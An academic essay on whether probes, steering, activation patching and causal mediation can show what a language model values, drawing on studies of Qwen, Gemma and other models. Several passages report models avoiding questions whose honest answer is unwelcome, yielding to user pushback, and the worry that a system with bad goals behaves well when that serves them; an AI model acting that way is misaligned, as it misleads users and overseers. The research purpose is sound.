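# Internal goal representations as grounds for attributing values to neural networks

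## Words, actions and internal states as evidence of what a network values

Saying that a neural network has values means that it cares about honesty, for instance, or dislikes tedious work, and that this helps explain what it does. Evidence can come from what the network says about itself, what it chooses, or the internal states that produce both. Its words and choices often disagree. Internal states then seem a natural way to decide between them, since a researcher with access to a network can record every number it computes, which nobody can do with a person.

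Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 language models are close to a textbook example of the disagreement. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) asked 115 models what creative-writing prompt they would choose purely for their own enjoyment. In 82 to 95 percent of conversations, the Qwen 3.5 models responded with a denial both to this question and to a later one about the quality of their thinking.

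Language models can choose between tasks in an orderly way. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3.5-122B and Google's Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and told them to do one from each pair. The pool of 6,000 tasks ranged from maths problems to requests for harmful material. The researchers used the choices to compute a utility score for each task. The larger the gap between two tasks' scores, the more consistently the model chose the higher-scoring one. Gemma strongly preferred maths and fiction and strongly avoided harmful requests, according to an earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*.

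Gilg and colleagues also showed each model one task at a time, without offering a choice, and recorded the numbers it computed while reading. A pattern in those numbers predicted the utilities of tasks not used to fit it, with a correlation of about 0.94 on Qwen and 0.87 on Gemma. Harmful tasks scored lower on this pattern than benign ones. The evidence therefore includes a denial, a consistent habit of choosing, and an internal signal that matches the habit. These findings are not fully comparable, because DeTure gives figures for the Qwen 3.5 family and not for the 122-billion-parameter model, and asked about writing prompts, not harmful tasks.

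A model's *stated values* are what it says it values, and its *enacted values* are what its choices promote. On one view, it also has *operative values*, which are the internal states through which considerations change its choices.

### Why statements mislead

DeTure argues that models' denials about themselves are trained in, and points out that they cluster by company, with Meta's Llama models hardly ever producing them. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) argues that if training rewarded a model for denying some property, the denial is no evidence that the model lacks it. That seems right, but the denial is no evidence that the model has the property either, and it could still be true. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites work in which models denied being sentient, and classifiers trained on their internal states gave no clear sign that the denials were untruthful. Sentience is different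 from preference, but the result is a reason not to assume that a denial is false because it was trained.

A model's claim to have a preference is no more reliable as evidence than its denial of one. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes further training Kimi-K2.6 on stories whose narration implied that a helper liked, or disliked, spreadsheet work. When later asked to choose between a logic task and one about comforting films and books, the "likes" version stated a preference for logic 61 percent of the time and the "dislikes" version 32 percent. Neither task type had appeared in the stories. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, conclude that asking a model about its states is unlikely to be informative, because genuine introspection, superficial pattern-matching and a fixed script could all produce the same answer.

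*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) directly tested how well such answers match a model's behaviour. In nine evaluations, it measured how often a model did something under various conditions, such as dropping a correct answer when a user pushed back, and compared those rates with the model's own predictions. The average correlation was 0.04. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but the same model's predictions about "capable AI agents in general" matched its own behaviour just as well, at 0.28. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give in to pushback 0 percent of the time in every subject. For harmful behaviours, models' predictions about themselves were 0.15 lower than their predictions about a generic agent. Predicting conduct is different from stating values, but the correlation still only reached 0.09 when Blandfort and Pawar framed the choices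 as conflicts between the model's stated values.

### Why choices mislead

Choices seem to be stronger evidence than words, because the chooser bears the consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The models strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This feature lowered a question's rating by about 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means the models would choose an otherwise similar question without it roughly six times in seven.

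This pattern could come from a wish to please users, an aversion to conflict, or a habit of avoiding questions that went badly in training. Wang and colleagues reasonably define a preference as a disposition to choose, but this means their result cannot distinguish between these explanations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise a more worrying version of the problem, in which a system with bad goals behaves well whenever doing so serves those goals.

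Failures are also ambiguous evidence of what a model values. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate mazes drawn in text. As the mazes grew larger and more cluttered, a smaller share of its moves were optimal. The model was worse at reaching the exit in these mazes, which doesn't show that it wanted to reach it less. In one variant, the maze contained a key but no door to open. The model still collected the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves went towards it. The model may value keys, but more likely it has learned from many games in which keys are worth having.

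Some conflicts between words and choices may not be real. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the value rankings that 24 models stated with the rankings implied by their decisions in moral dilemmas. When the models could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to the abstract questions, they did so in 48 to 100 percent of cases. Discarding those weak comparisons raised the agreement between words and choices for Llama-3.1-405B from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the models could also abstain in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many of them. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on whether models can decline to choose, and a forced choice can create a preference as well as reveal one. Gilg and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used forced choices. Gemma's preferences are at least stable, since utilities from three reruns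 of the measurement correlated at 0.94 with the original.

The kind of choice examined also matters. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) found that models' preferences reliably predicted the advice they gave, but found no sign that the models performed better on complex agentic tasks for the entities they preferred.

### What there is to look at inside

A neural network is a long calculation involving two kinds of numbers. The *weights* stay fixed once training ends, while the network computes new *activations* for each input. The calculation runs in stages called *layers* (62 in Gemma-3-27B), each of which works on the output of the one before.

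A language model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds to it. The running total is called the *residual stream*. At the word "bank", for example, the vector might start out encoding little more than the identity of the word, and by the middle layers also encode that the passage is about a river. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

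A *direction* is a fixed pattern across those numbers. How far an activation lies along it can represent the strength of a feature. For example, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* reports that, across a range of models, one direction mostly captures whether a text is positive or negative.

A *probe* is a simple model that reads a quantity from activations. Gilg and colleagues used a weighted sum,

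$$\hat{\mu} = w \cdot x + b,$$

where $x$ is the activation vector, $w$ the direction, $b$ a constant and $\hat{\mu}$ the predicted utility. Fitting the probe means choosing $w$ and $b$ so that the predictions match known utilities. In a toy network with three numbers in its residual stream, if $w = (1, 0, 2)$, $b = 0$ and some task produces $x = (2, 1, -1)$, the task scores $2 + 0 - 2 = 0$. A good fit proves less than one might hope. Probes detect correlations and not causes, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn. If a model happens to favour maths, a probe can do well just by detecting maths.

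*Steering* tests for causal effects by changing the activations instead of reading them. While the network runs, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to an activation $a$, which becomes $a + \alpha v$ in the notation of *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025), and observes the effect on the output. In the toy network, adding half of $w$ turns $x$ into $(2.5, 1, 0)$ and raises the task's score from 0 to 2.5. Only an experiment can show whether the network then picks the task more often.

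Gilg and colleagues changed Gemma's choices by adding their direction at the words of one task and subtracting it at the words of the other. The probability of choosing the first task went from about 0.01 at the most negative setting to about 0.99 at the most positive, and a random direction of equal size had no effect. The methods they tried on Qwen produced no comparable change. This is awkward because Qwen is the model family with the well-documented denials. Its internal signal predicts its choices, but nobody has yet shown that the signal influences them.

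*Activation patching* copies activations from one run of a network into another. Suppose a model refuses a request that mentions a bomb and accepts the same request about a cake. A researcher can copy the activation at a single token from the cake run into the bomb run. If the model now accepts, the activation at that token accounts for the different responses. Gilg and colleagues used patching to show that the marker that ends the user's turn plays an important part in Gemma's task choices, mostly in the middle layers.

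An experiment by Berg and Kaiser is evidence that these methods recover more than what can be read in the transcript. A model wrote short passages about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", with no steering. Berg and Kaiser then fed the finished text through the model again and steered it towards positive or negative feeling only while it processed the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked which zone it would continue in. The visible text was identical in every condition, but in five of seven models the choice shifted robustly with the strength of the steering.

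### How training produces a policy

Developers train language models in two broad phases. In *pre-training*, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of mostly human writing. In *post-training*, developers shape it into something people can use, typically a helpful character called the Assistant. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compares the network to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's novel. This comparison raises the question of whether an internal state would be evidence of the network's values or the Assistant's.

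Post-training often includes *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things out and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is the *reward*. The *policy*, the part of the system that selects actions, can be written as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. In a maze, the states are squares, the actions are moves, and the reward might be 1 for reaching the exit. For a chat model, the state is the conversation so far, an action is the next token, and the reward usually grades a whole answer. Reward is part of the training process, so a finished policy can run without receiving any, and nothing guarantees that the policy represents the reward or has it as a goal.

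### Three senses of "value"

The word "value" now has three meanings that are easy to confuse. In the ethical or psychological sense, a value is something a system cares about.

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward a policy can expect from there on,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right],$$

where $r_0$ is the reward for the next move, $r_1$ for the one after, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts rewards that come later. Two moves from an exit worth 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Some learning systems contain a separate component, the critic, that estimates this quantity. An accurate estimate of future reward is still only an estimate, and a weather forecaster can predict rain without wanting any.

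Finally, in computing, a "value" is any number. Language models store vectors called "values" for each token they have read (the V in "KV cache", the memory that Berg and Kaiser manipulated), but this use of the word has nothing to do with caring about something.

Some researchers settle by definition what counts as a network's values. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) defines AI values as behavioural traits that a model can express in the text it generates. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses "value" and "preference" as operational descriptions of measured behaviour and internal representations. Both usages suit their purposes, but they can't help decide whether a network that says one thing and does another cares about either.

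### The claim that internal states come first

This section examines the claim that internal states take precedence over words and actions in determining what a network values. On this claim, if a network's statements and conduct conflict, it values whatever its operative states favour. This is a strong form of *realism about network values*, the view that there are facts about what a network values and that its internal states at least partly determine them.

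For the claim to hold, some internal state would have to represent how good or bad a thing is for the system, not just what the thing is like. Gilg and colleagues illustrate the difference with an ice cream, which one can represent as good or as cold. The network's choices would also have to causally depend on that state. Tests of causal mediation check for this dependence, but the evidence on Qwen so far does not show it.

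Anyone who uses a reading of the internal state to overrule behaviour would also need a reason to trust the reading more than the behaviour. Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe to choices, so when the probe and the choices disagree, a sceptic can always reply that the probe is wrong. Readings of the state would also have to be consistent. Gilg and colleagues found several unrelated directions that track Gemma's preferences, and they claim only that such a direction exists, not that it is unique. When they told Gemma to play an evil character, their signal reversed and rated harmful tasks above benign ones.

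Deflationists reject the search for internal states behind a network's values, because they think talk of values needs no inner counterpart. Eliminativists among them hold that nothing inside a network corresponds to the word "values", so attributions of values are false. Instrumentalists treat these attributions as tools for prediction, which are successful if they predict Qwen's choices well, whether or not anyone finds an internal state behind those choices.

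## What makes an internal state a value and not a description

To answer the deflationists, a realist has to explain what kind of internal state would be a value. The state has to represent something, because otherwise it is only a number that correlates with the model's choices. It also has to be more than a description, since a network can represent that a task involves arithmetic without valuing arithmetic.

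### When an activation represents something

Philosophers don't agree on what representation is. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about language models to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) tries to avoid the problem by arguing that language models meet a key condition of each of the leading theories of representation.

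According to informational theories, a state represents something only if it carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske required the state to make the represented fact certain, given suitable background conditions, while others require only that it make the fact more probable. Probes are a natural way to look for such information. Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the network's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7 percent of the time.

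The probes might be computing the board themselves instead of reading it from the network. If the activations encoded only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules and reconstruct the board from that list. Jerry Fodor's causal condition rules this case out, because it requires a representation to help produce the system's behaviour. Li and colleagues edited the activations so that they encoded a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed as expected.

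Fodor also required representations to interact roughly as common-sense psychology describes, and here the evidence is mixed. Othello-GPT can predict permissible moves even on boards that no legal game could reach, so it isn't just recalling games. But Goldstein and Levinstein also cite evidence that it predicts moves from the board using thousands of one-off rules, which they concede may make its behaviour less psychological.

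Structural theories require the relations among internal states to mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, examples that paired names for reds with numerical colour codes. It could then match names for blues to their codes, which suggests that its colour concepts stand in something like the right relations to each other. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that structure alone doesn't determine what a state represents, because different sets of things can stand in the same relations.

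Finally, teleosemantic theories derive a state's content from its function, meaning whatever explains why a selection process kept it. For example, toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. On these theories, the states represent such objects because responding to them helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is also a selection process, because it retains weights that reduce error. They don't think it matters to the theory that training updates, unlike mutations, aren't random.

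This is a good case that language models represent boards and colours, but the same case is harder to make for values. Li and colleagues could compare their probes' readings with a real Othello board, whereas a reading of what a model prefers has no separate object to be compared with, only the model's choices. The structural condition is too easy to meet, since a ranking of tasks from worst to best is a very simple structure that many things share. The teleosemantic condition has a different problem, because pre-training selects for predicting text by people who like and dislike things. The function of an internal "liking" state may therefore be to represent the preferences of whoever is speaking in the text.

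Whether an internal state is a value therefore depends mostly on the causal condition. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but they find the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act that desires require.

### Directive and descriptive content

Millikan (1995) distinguishes two kinds of representation using a list of groceries. If it is a shopping list and doesn't match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag. If it is an inventory, the mistake is in the list. Millikan calls the shopping list *directive* and the inventory *descriptive*. Philosophers usually distinguish desires from beliefs in the same way, according to Lauria and Deonna's introduction to *The Nature of Desire* (2017). A belief should change to fit the world, while a desire calls for the world to change to fit it. This difference is known as *direction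 of fit*.

A shopping list and an inventory can be identical word for word and differ only in how they are used. The same should hold for activations, so nobody can tell from the pattern alone whether it is a directive or a description. Petersen (2020) argues more generally in *Machines learning values* that looking at a machine's state is typically not enough to determine the content of its values. Petersen also doubts that the line between directives and descriptions is sharp. The goal "gather the purple berries" is a directive for the processes that control movement, but relative to the goal of nutrition, it is a hypothesis about what will help.

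Evaluations are especially hard to classify. Suppose a network attaches the number 0.9 to the action of opening a door. This could mean "open the door", or it could mean "opening the door is worth 0.9". The difference matters because only the second can be false. *Directive Content* (Butlin 2021) addresses this problem, and its abstract on PhilPeople acknowledges that we do not know what determines whether a given representation is an instruction or a description. One plausible clue is how the rest of the network uses the number. If the network just performs whichever action has the highest number, both readings fit. If it also weighs the number against the action's drawbacks, or lowers it on learning that the room behind the door is empty, then the number looks more like an estimate of worth.

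According to *Patrick Butlin*, a short profile on organism.earth, Butlin's 2015 doctoral thesis argued that desires represent values and are not direct instructions for action. If that is right, a desire is a kind of description, distinguished from others because it describes how good something is. Gilg and colleagues, who include Butlin, use a similar idea and call an internal state that registers how good something is for the model at that moment an *evaluative representation*.

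### Desire as motivation and desire as evaluation

The most widely held theory of desire is the action-based or motivational theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this theory, Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get herself some. She may also feel good about tea and keep thinking about it, but these are side effects of her desire.

The main alternative is the evaluative theory, which Lauria and Deonna trace back to Aristotle. It holds that to desire something is to represent it as good. The best-known example supporting it comes from Warren Quinn (1993), who imagined a man disposed to switch on every radio he comes across. The man doesn't enjoy doing this or want to hear music, and he sees nothing good in it. Quinn's intuition is that the man does not desire to turn on radios, despite his disposition to do so. A language model that reliably picks maths problems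 could be in the same position, and more data about its choices wouldn't show whether it was.

The evaluative theory also has problems. People can think well of something without being moved to pursue it. They also seem to stop desiring things once they have them, which philosophers call the "death of desire". Someone who wants to climb Mount Etna no longer has that desire after climbing it, though the climb may seem as good as ever. Pineda-Oliva argues in *Defending the motivational theory of desire* that the evaluative theory fails because of this problem, and that a version repaired to avoid it is not relevantly different from the motivational theory. Similarly, if a network's internal signal stayed equally high for a finished task and for one still to be done, it would look more like approval than desire.

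A network might also have goals without having desires in the fuller sense. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers holds that many philosophers conflate goal states with affective desires, which are closely related to pleasure. He also holds that pleasure and displeasure play a part in almost all human decisions.

### Whether language agents have desires

The most ambitious argument for desires in existing AI systems concerns *language agents*, which are programs that wrap a language model in memory files and planning routines. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) focuses on the agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a written backstory that includes its goals. A file called the memory stream records what the agent observes, and the language model uses this material to plan the agent's day. One agent's goal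 was to plan a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident of the town, asked what activities they would like and worked their suggestions into its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such an agent has desires on most of the leading theories. They use Robert Stalnaker's version of the action-based theory, on which people desire something if they are inclined to do whatever would achieve it if their beliefs were true. The party planner fits this definition well. Some philosophers add that desires direct attention, and the Smallville agents consult their goals when deciding whether to attend to a new observation. Interpretationists hold that having desires means behaving in a way that desires make sense of, so they should also accept that the party planner has desires.

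Fodor's theory is more demanding because it requires an inner state that has meaning, causes behaviour and broadly obeys the generalisations of common-sense psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that the agent has such a state, which is a sentence in its memory stream of the form "You desire that...". They point out that the language of thought other philosophers have speculated about is, for these agents, English.

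The main exception is the *hedonic theory*, which holds that desiring something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. On this theory, an agent that can't feel anything has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt the theory because they can conceive of someone who acts purely from duty and takes no pleasure in it.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does little to locate values inside a neural network. The party planner's desire is a line of text in a file, which anyone can read and a programmer could delete. The desire would belong to the whole agent, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the language model within it to a person's cerebral cortex. Gemma's preference for maths does not depend on such a file, so if Gemma has operative values, they must be somewhere in its activations. The argument does give a reason to think that having desires requires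 less than many people assume.

Butlin is less sure that it is so low. *Desire in AI* (2026) considers arguments on both sides, and his summary on PhilPeople gives three considerations that seem to favour attributing desires to AI: chatbots appear to express desires, many AI systems arguably pursue goals such as winning games or helping users, and reinforcement learning resembles forms of learning associated with human and animal desires. The first is weak, because training easily changes what models claim about themselves. The other two concern the pursuit of goals, and Butlin is unsure whether that is enough for desire.

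Butlin set out these doubts in a 2024 reply to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, which the Sorbonne teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* summarise. He grants that the Smallville agents are agents. His criterion for agency is sensitivity to instrumental value: a system must change in response to information about its goals and so become more likely to achieve them over several steps. Chatbots trained by reinforcement learning also meet this criterion, with qualifications, while those without such training are borderline.

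But the man with the radios also has something like a goal, so Butlin proposes two further conditions for desire. First, the system must use the state in practical reasoning, so that it counts as a failure if the chosen action doesn't serve the objective. A language model's basic function is to predict the next token, and it is an empirical question whether it has also acquired the function of reasoning towards goals. Second, the system must acquire and revise its desires through processes that tend to make them coherent. For example, frustration can prompt a person to give up one of two conflicting desires.

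On Butlin's account, the Smallville agents fail this second condition because their designers fix their goals, and their periodic "reflection" processes memories without changing the goals. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, however, write that the agents' goals can evolve over time and that reflection includes drawing conclusions about the agent's own values. So part of this disagreement is about how the software works, which someone could check.

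The condition also seems too strong. If a person woke up with new desires that fitted together well and guided their plans, it would be odd to deny that they wanted anything merely because the desires had the wrong history. Present coherence seems to matter more than history. And if history does count, an ordinary chat model may meet the condition better than the Smallville agents, because the same post-training shaped all its preferences.

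### A three-part test

Gilg and colleagues offer a test that doesn't require settling these disputes first. They count a direction in a network's activations as an evaluative representation if it has three properties:

1. Readings along it predict the model's preferences, including for new kinds of task and in new contexts.
2. If the model comes to favour a task more or less than before, the reading for that task shifts accordingly.
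3. Steering with it alters the model's choices.

A toy version of their ice cream example shows why all three are necessary. Suppose a network chooses between ice cream and soup. It represents how cold each one is with a number $c$, which is 3 for ice cream and −2 for soup. It then computes how good each one is,

$$g = s \cdot c,$$

where $s$ is 1 on a hot day and −1 on a cold day, and picks the option with the higher $g$.

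| | Ice cream: cold ($c$) | Soup: cold ($c$) | Ice cream: good ($g$) | Soup: good ($g$) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot day | 3 | −2 | 3 | −2 | Ice cream |
| Cold day | 3 | −2 | −3 | 2 | Soup |

A researcher who studied this network only in summer would find that $c$ predicts its choices perfectly. In winter, however, $c$ predicts every choice incorrectly, while $g$ predicts correctly all year, so only $g$ has the first property. The two also differ on the second property. Ice cream is as cold in January as in July, so its $c$ stays at 3, but its $g$ falls from 3 to −3 as the network's preference reverses.

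A convincing steering experiment should cover contexts in which the model's preferences differ, because steering a purely descriptive representation can also change a choice. If the researcher adds 6 to the soup's $c$, which represents coldness, on a hot day, the soup's $g$ becomes 4 and the network switches to soup. On a cold day, the same change lowers the soup's $g$ to −4, and the network switches away from soup. Adding 6 to the soup's $g$ favours soup on both days. Gilg and colleagues did steer Gemma under several personas as well as in its default character.

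A state could still pass the test by being a decision rather than an evaluation. A state meaning "I am about to pick this" would predict choices, change whenever they changed and alter them under steering. It would be a directive in Millikan's sense, and the test can't distinguish it from a representation of worth. Gilg and colleagues took their readings from single tasks, which makes this explanation less likely, though a model reading one request may already be deciding whether to comply. The state could also represent what the current character is supposed to like. Gilg and colleagues respond that steering can make the model choose a task that goes against its persona prompt, which is some evidence against simple compliance with the prompt.

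### How the test relates to theories of desire

A state that passes the test mostly satisfies the action-based theory, since it helps dispose the model to choose one thing over another, but the test doesn't show that the state is connected with belief. Someone who wants tea goes to the cupboard or the drawer depending on where they think the tea is. A model choosing between two tasks printed side by side doesn't have to work out how to get either of them. A stronger experiment would put the tasks behind two doors, tell the model which was where, and check whether steering it towards a task shifted its choice towards the door it had been told that task was behind. The result would also bear on Fodor's requirement that inner states obey common-sense psychology and on Butlin's practical reasoning condition.

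However, the action-based theory doesn't require any particular inner state. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call such views "representationally lightweight". A supporter could attribute desires to Qwen based only on its consistent choices, even though nobody has managed to steer them. So the most popular theory of desire gives little support to the claim that internal states take precedence over behaviour.

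The evaluative theory gives it more, because on that theory a desire just is a representation of something as good. But the man with the radios is a problem here too. The state that produces his urge would predict when he turns on a radio, vary with the urge, and change his behaviour if a surgeon altered it. The best reply is that his urge concerns only radios. A single state that ranks maths, fiction and harmful requests on one scale, and generalises to topics the researchers left out when fitting it, looks much more like a general assessment of worth than a collection of separate urges. The breadth of the first property therefore matters more than it might seem.

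The test does not distinguish what a system values for its own sake from what it values as a means. Petersen's example is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, which learned to value its queen in chess but would sacrifice it to win. Similarly, a model might represent helpful answers as good only because they lead to something else.

Most ordinary ideas of a value also require stability, which is in tension with the second property. Gilg and colleagues found that an instruction such as "you adore cheese" raised their direction's scores for tasks involving cheese. An evaluative representation should change in this way when preferences change, but nobody would say that a person who could be made to love cheese by one sentence had deep values about it. The test is better suited to finding what a model favours at a given moment than what it values over time. Gilg and colleagues suggest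 that an entity's life can go well or badly only if it has broadly consistent preferences.

The hedonic theory also requires feeling, as does the philosopher Friedrich's version of the evaluative theory, which holds that desiring coffee involves a distinctive feeling of needing it. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* raises a related question about welfare. Many philosophers who think that satisfying desires makes a life go better count only "genuine" desires, which exclude compulsions. If genuine desires must be connected to conscious experience, systems without consciousness may not have any.

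In his 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin asks which internal states could be experiences that feel good or bad. He argues that many apparently evaluative representations in AI are candidates, but not all. For instance, the scores that some game-playing networks assign to possible actions seem to him more like feelings of motivation, because they are the final output of evaluating an action and do not feed into further thought. Gilg and colleagues note that some theories of consciousness treat evaluative representations as necessary but not sufficient for experiences that feel good or bad, and they do not take their results to show that language models can have such experiences.

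## Causal mediation as the test of which values are at work

A direction could pass Gilg and colleagues' three-part test even if normal variation along it had no effect. Similarly, a boiler could have a stiff dial that drifts upwards as the water warms. Forcing the dial round can turn the heating up, but on a normal day the thermostat does that and the dial only moves in response.

The definition of operative values closes this gap by requiring considerations to change the network's choices through the state. A consideration is anything in the input that bears on the choice, such as a remark that a patient is waiting for the answer. The remark has to change the state, and that change has to alter the choice. Statisticians call this pattern *causal mediation*, with the state as the *mediator*.

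### Total, direct and indirect effects

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the standard quantities for causal mediation in 2001. One of his examples was a drug with a side effect that leads patients to take aspirin. The aspirin also affects the disease, so the drug works partly by itself and partly through the aspirin. To isolate the drug's own contribution, one would give patients the drug but hold their aspirin at the amount they would have taken without the drug. To isolate the aspirin's contribution, one would withhold the drug but give patients the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it.

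In a language model, the prompt plays the part of the drug and an internal state plays the part of the aspirin. Suppose a model chooses between summarising a medical leaflet (task A) and writing a limerick (task B). The original prompt $p_0$ only lists the tasks, and the new prompt $p_1$ adds that a patient is waiting for the summary. Let $M(p)$ be the value the candidate state takes when the model reads prompt $p$. Let $Y(p, m)$ be the probability of choosing A when the model reads $p$ while a researcher holds the state at $m$. The total effect, the natural indirect effect and the natural direct effect are then

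$$\mathrm{TE} = Y(p_1, M(p_1)) - Y(p_0, M(p_0)),$$

$$\mathrm{NIE} = Y(p_0, M(p_1)) - Y(p_0, M(p_0)),$$

$$\mathrm{NDE} = Y(p_1, M(p_0)) - Y(p_0, M(p_0)).$$

Measuring all three takes four runs of the model:

| Prompt | State | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.30 |
| New | New | 0.80 |
| Original | New | 0.65 |
| New | Original | 0.45 |

The total effect is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. Changing only the state gives an indirect effect of 0.65 − 0.30 = 0.35, and changing the prompt while holding the state fixed gives a direct effect of 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. So the state mediates 70 percent of the total effect, and the rest doesn't pass through it.

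Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied these definitions to gender bias in OpenAI's language model GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "she" a probability of 22.4 percent and "he" 3.1 percent, so "he" was 0.14 times as likely as "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised that ratio to 13.1. Vig and colleagues then measured how much of such effects passed through particular parts of the network. In a related experiment with pronouns, they intervened on attention heads, the components that let one token draw on information from others. Intervening on ten of the 144 heads in the small version of GPT-2 was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them.

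Vig and colleagues also point out that a researcher can run the same network on any combination of prompt and state, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. All four rows of the table are therefore measurements, while in a clinical trial the last two would rest on assumptions.

### What patching, ablation and steering show

Patching can produce both of the mixed runs. Copying the state from the new prompt into a run on the original one tests *sufficiency*, or whether the change in the state is enough to shift the choice when nothing else changes. Copying the old state into a run on the new prompt tests *necessity*, or how much of the effect disappears without that change. In the example, the state is sufficient for 0.35 of the effect. It is also necessary for 0.35, because freezing it lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.45.

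*Ablation* removes a state, or its component along some direction, instead of replacing it. It also tests necessity, but more crudely, because deleting the state removes everything else it contributed along with the effect of the waiting patient, and can leave the network in a condition that no prompt would produce.

Steering shows only that the network can use a state. The researcher decides how far to push, so a strong push may change the choice even if the prompt barely moves the state. Suppose adding 10 units of a direction makes the model choose A, but the news about the patient moves the state only 0.1 units along that direction. The steering experiment would succeed, but the direction would explain very little of the model's response to the news.

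### Pain and pleasure in Gemma-2-9B

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, used all three methods on a choice that looks like a conflict of values. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B to maximise its points by choosing 1, 2 or 3, with each number worth that many points. In some prompts, choosing 3 would also bring momentary pain, while in others choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The prompts gave the intensity as a number from 1 to 10 or in words such as "mild" and "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues had devised this kind of task in 2024 and found that some models gave up points to avoid pain or gain pleasure.

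Without pain or pleasure, Gemma chose 3 in all 50 runs. When 3 came with a numerical amount of pain, it never chose 3 in 498 valid answers. It also gave up a point for numerical amounts of pleasure, choosing 2 in 98 percent of answers. But when the prompt described the pleasure in words, it chose 2 only once in 400 answers. So Gemma usually gave up a point for pleasure rated 1 out of 10, but almost never for pleasure described as exhilarating. This pattern is hard to explain if the model weighs points against a single estimate of how pleasant an option is.

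Bianco and Shiller then looked for representations of pain and pleasure in the first 16 of the model's 42 layers. A probe could tell pain prompts from pleasure prompts perfectly from the earliest layers, which isn't surprising because the prompts contain the words "pain" and "pleasure". A classifier that only counted words and word pairs scored 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is oddly low given that the prompts contain those words. At the final token, the best probes for numerical intensity accounted for 80 percent of the variance in pain ratings and 83 percent in pleasure ratings. The researchers fitted and scored their probes on the same prompts, so these figures don't show that the probes would work on new ones.

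To intervene, they computed a "valence" direction by subtracting the average activation on pain prompts from the average on pleasure prompts. They measured its effect on the gap between the model's scores for the answers 2 and 3, which was 1.25 before any intervention. That corresponds to a 0.78 probability of choosing 2 if those were the only options. They made most of these interventions at the last token:

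- Adding 200 units of the direction at layer 15 raised the gap by 0.94, and subtracting 200 lowered it by 1.56. In probabilities, this is a range from about 0.42 to 0.90. Pushes of one or two units did essentially nothing.
- At layer 13 the effect reversed, so that pushing towards pleasure made the model less inclined to choose 2.
- The largest effects came from steering the output of the attention heads in layer 14, which moved the gap up by 2.00 or down by 2.19.
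- Removing the direction at layer 15 lowered the gap by only 0.125.
- Overwriting the whole activation at layer 15 with the average from pain prompts or from pleasure prompts did not change the gap at all.

As a check on their method, they also steered the model along the direction that separates "2" from "3" in its output. The same 200 units raised the gap by about 50, so the valence direction had little influence by comparison.

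The overwriting experiment comes closest to measuring an indirect effect, and its result was zero. Bianco and Shiller suggest that the averages were a poor match for the prompts they replaced. A more basic problem is that, with numerical ratings, pain prompts and pleasure prompts both lead the model to choose 2, so switching between them has almost no total effect for any state to mediate. Comparing the pain prompts with the prompts without pain would be more informative, because the model's choice changes almost completely between them.

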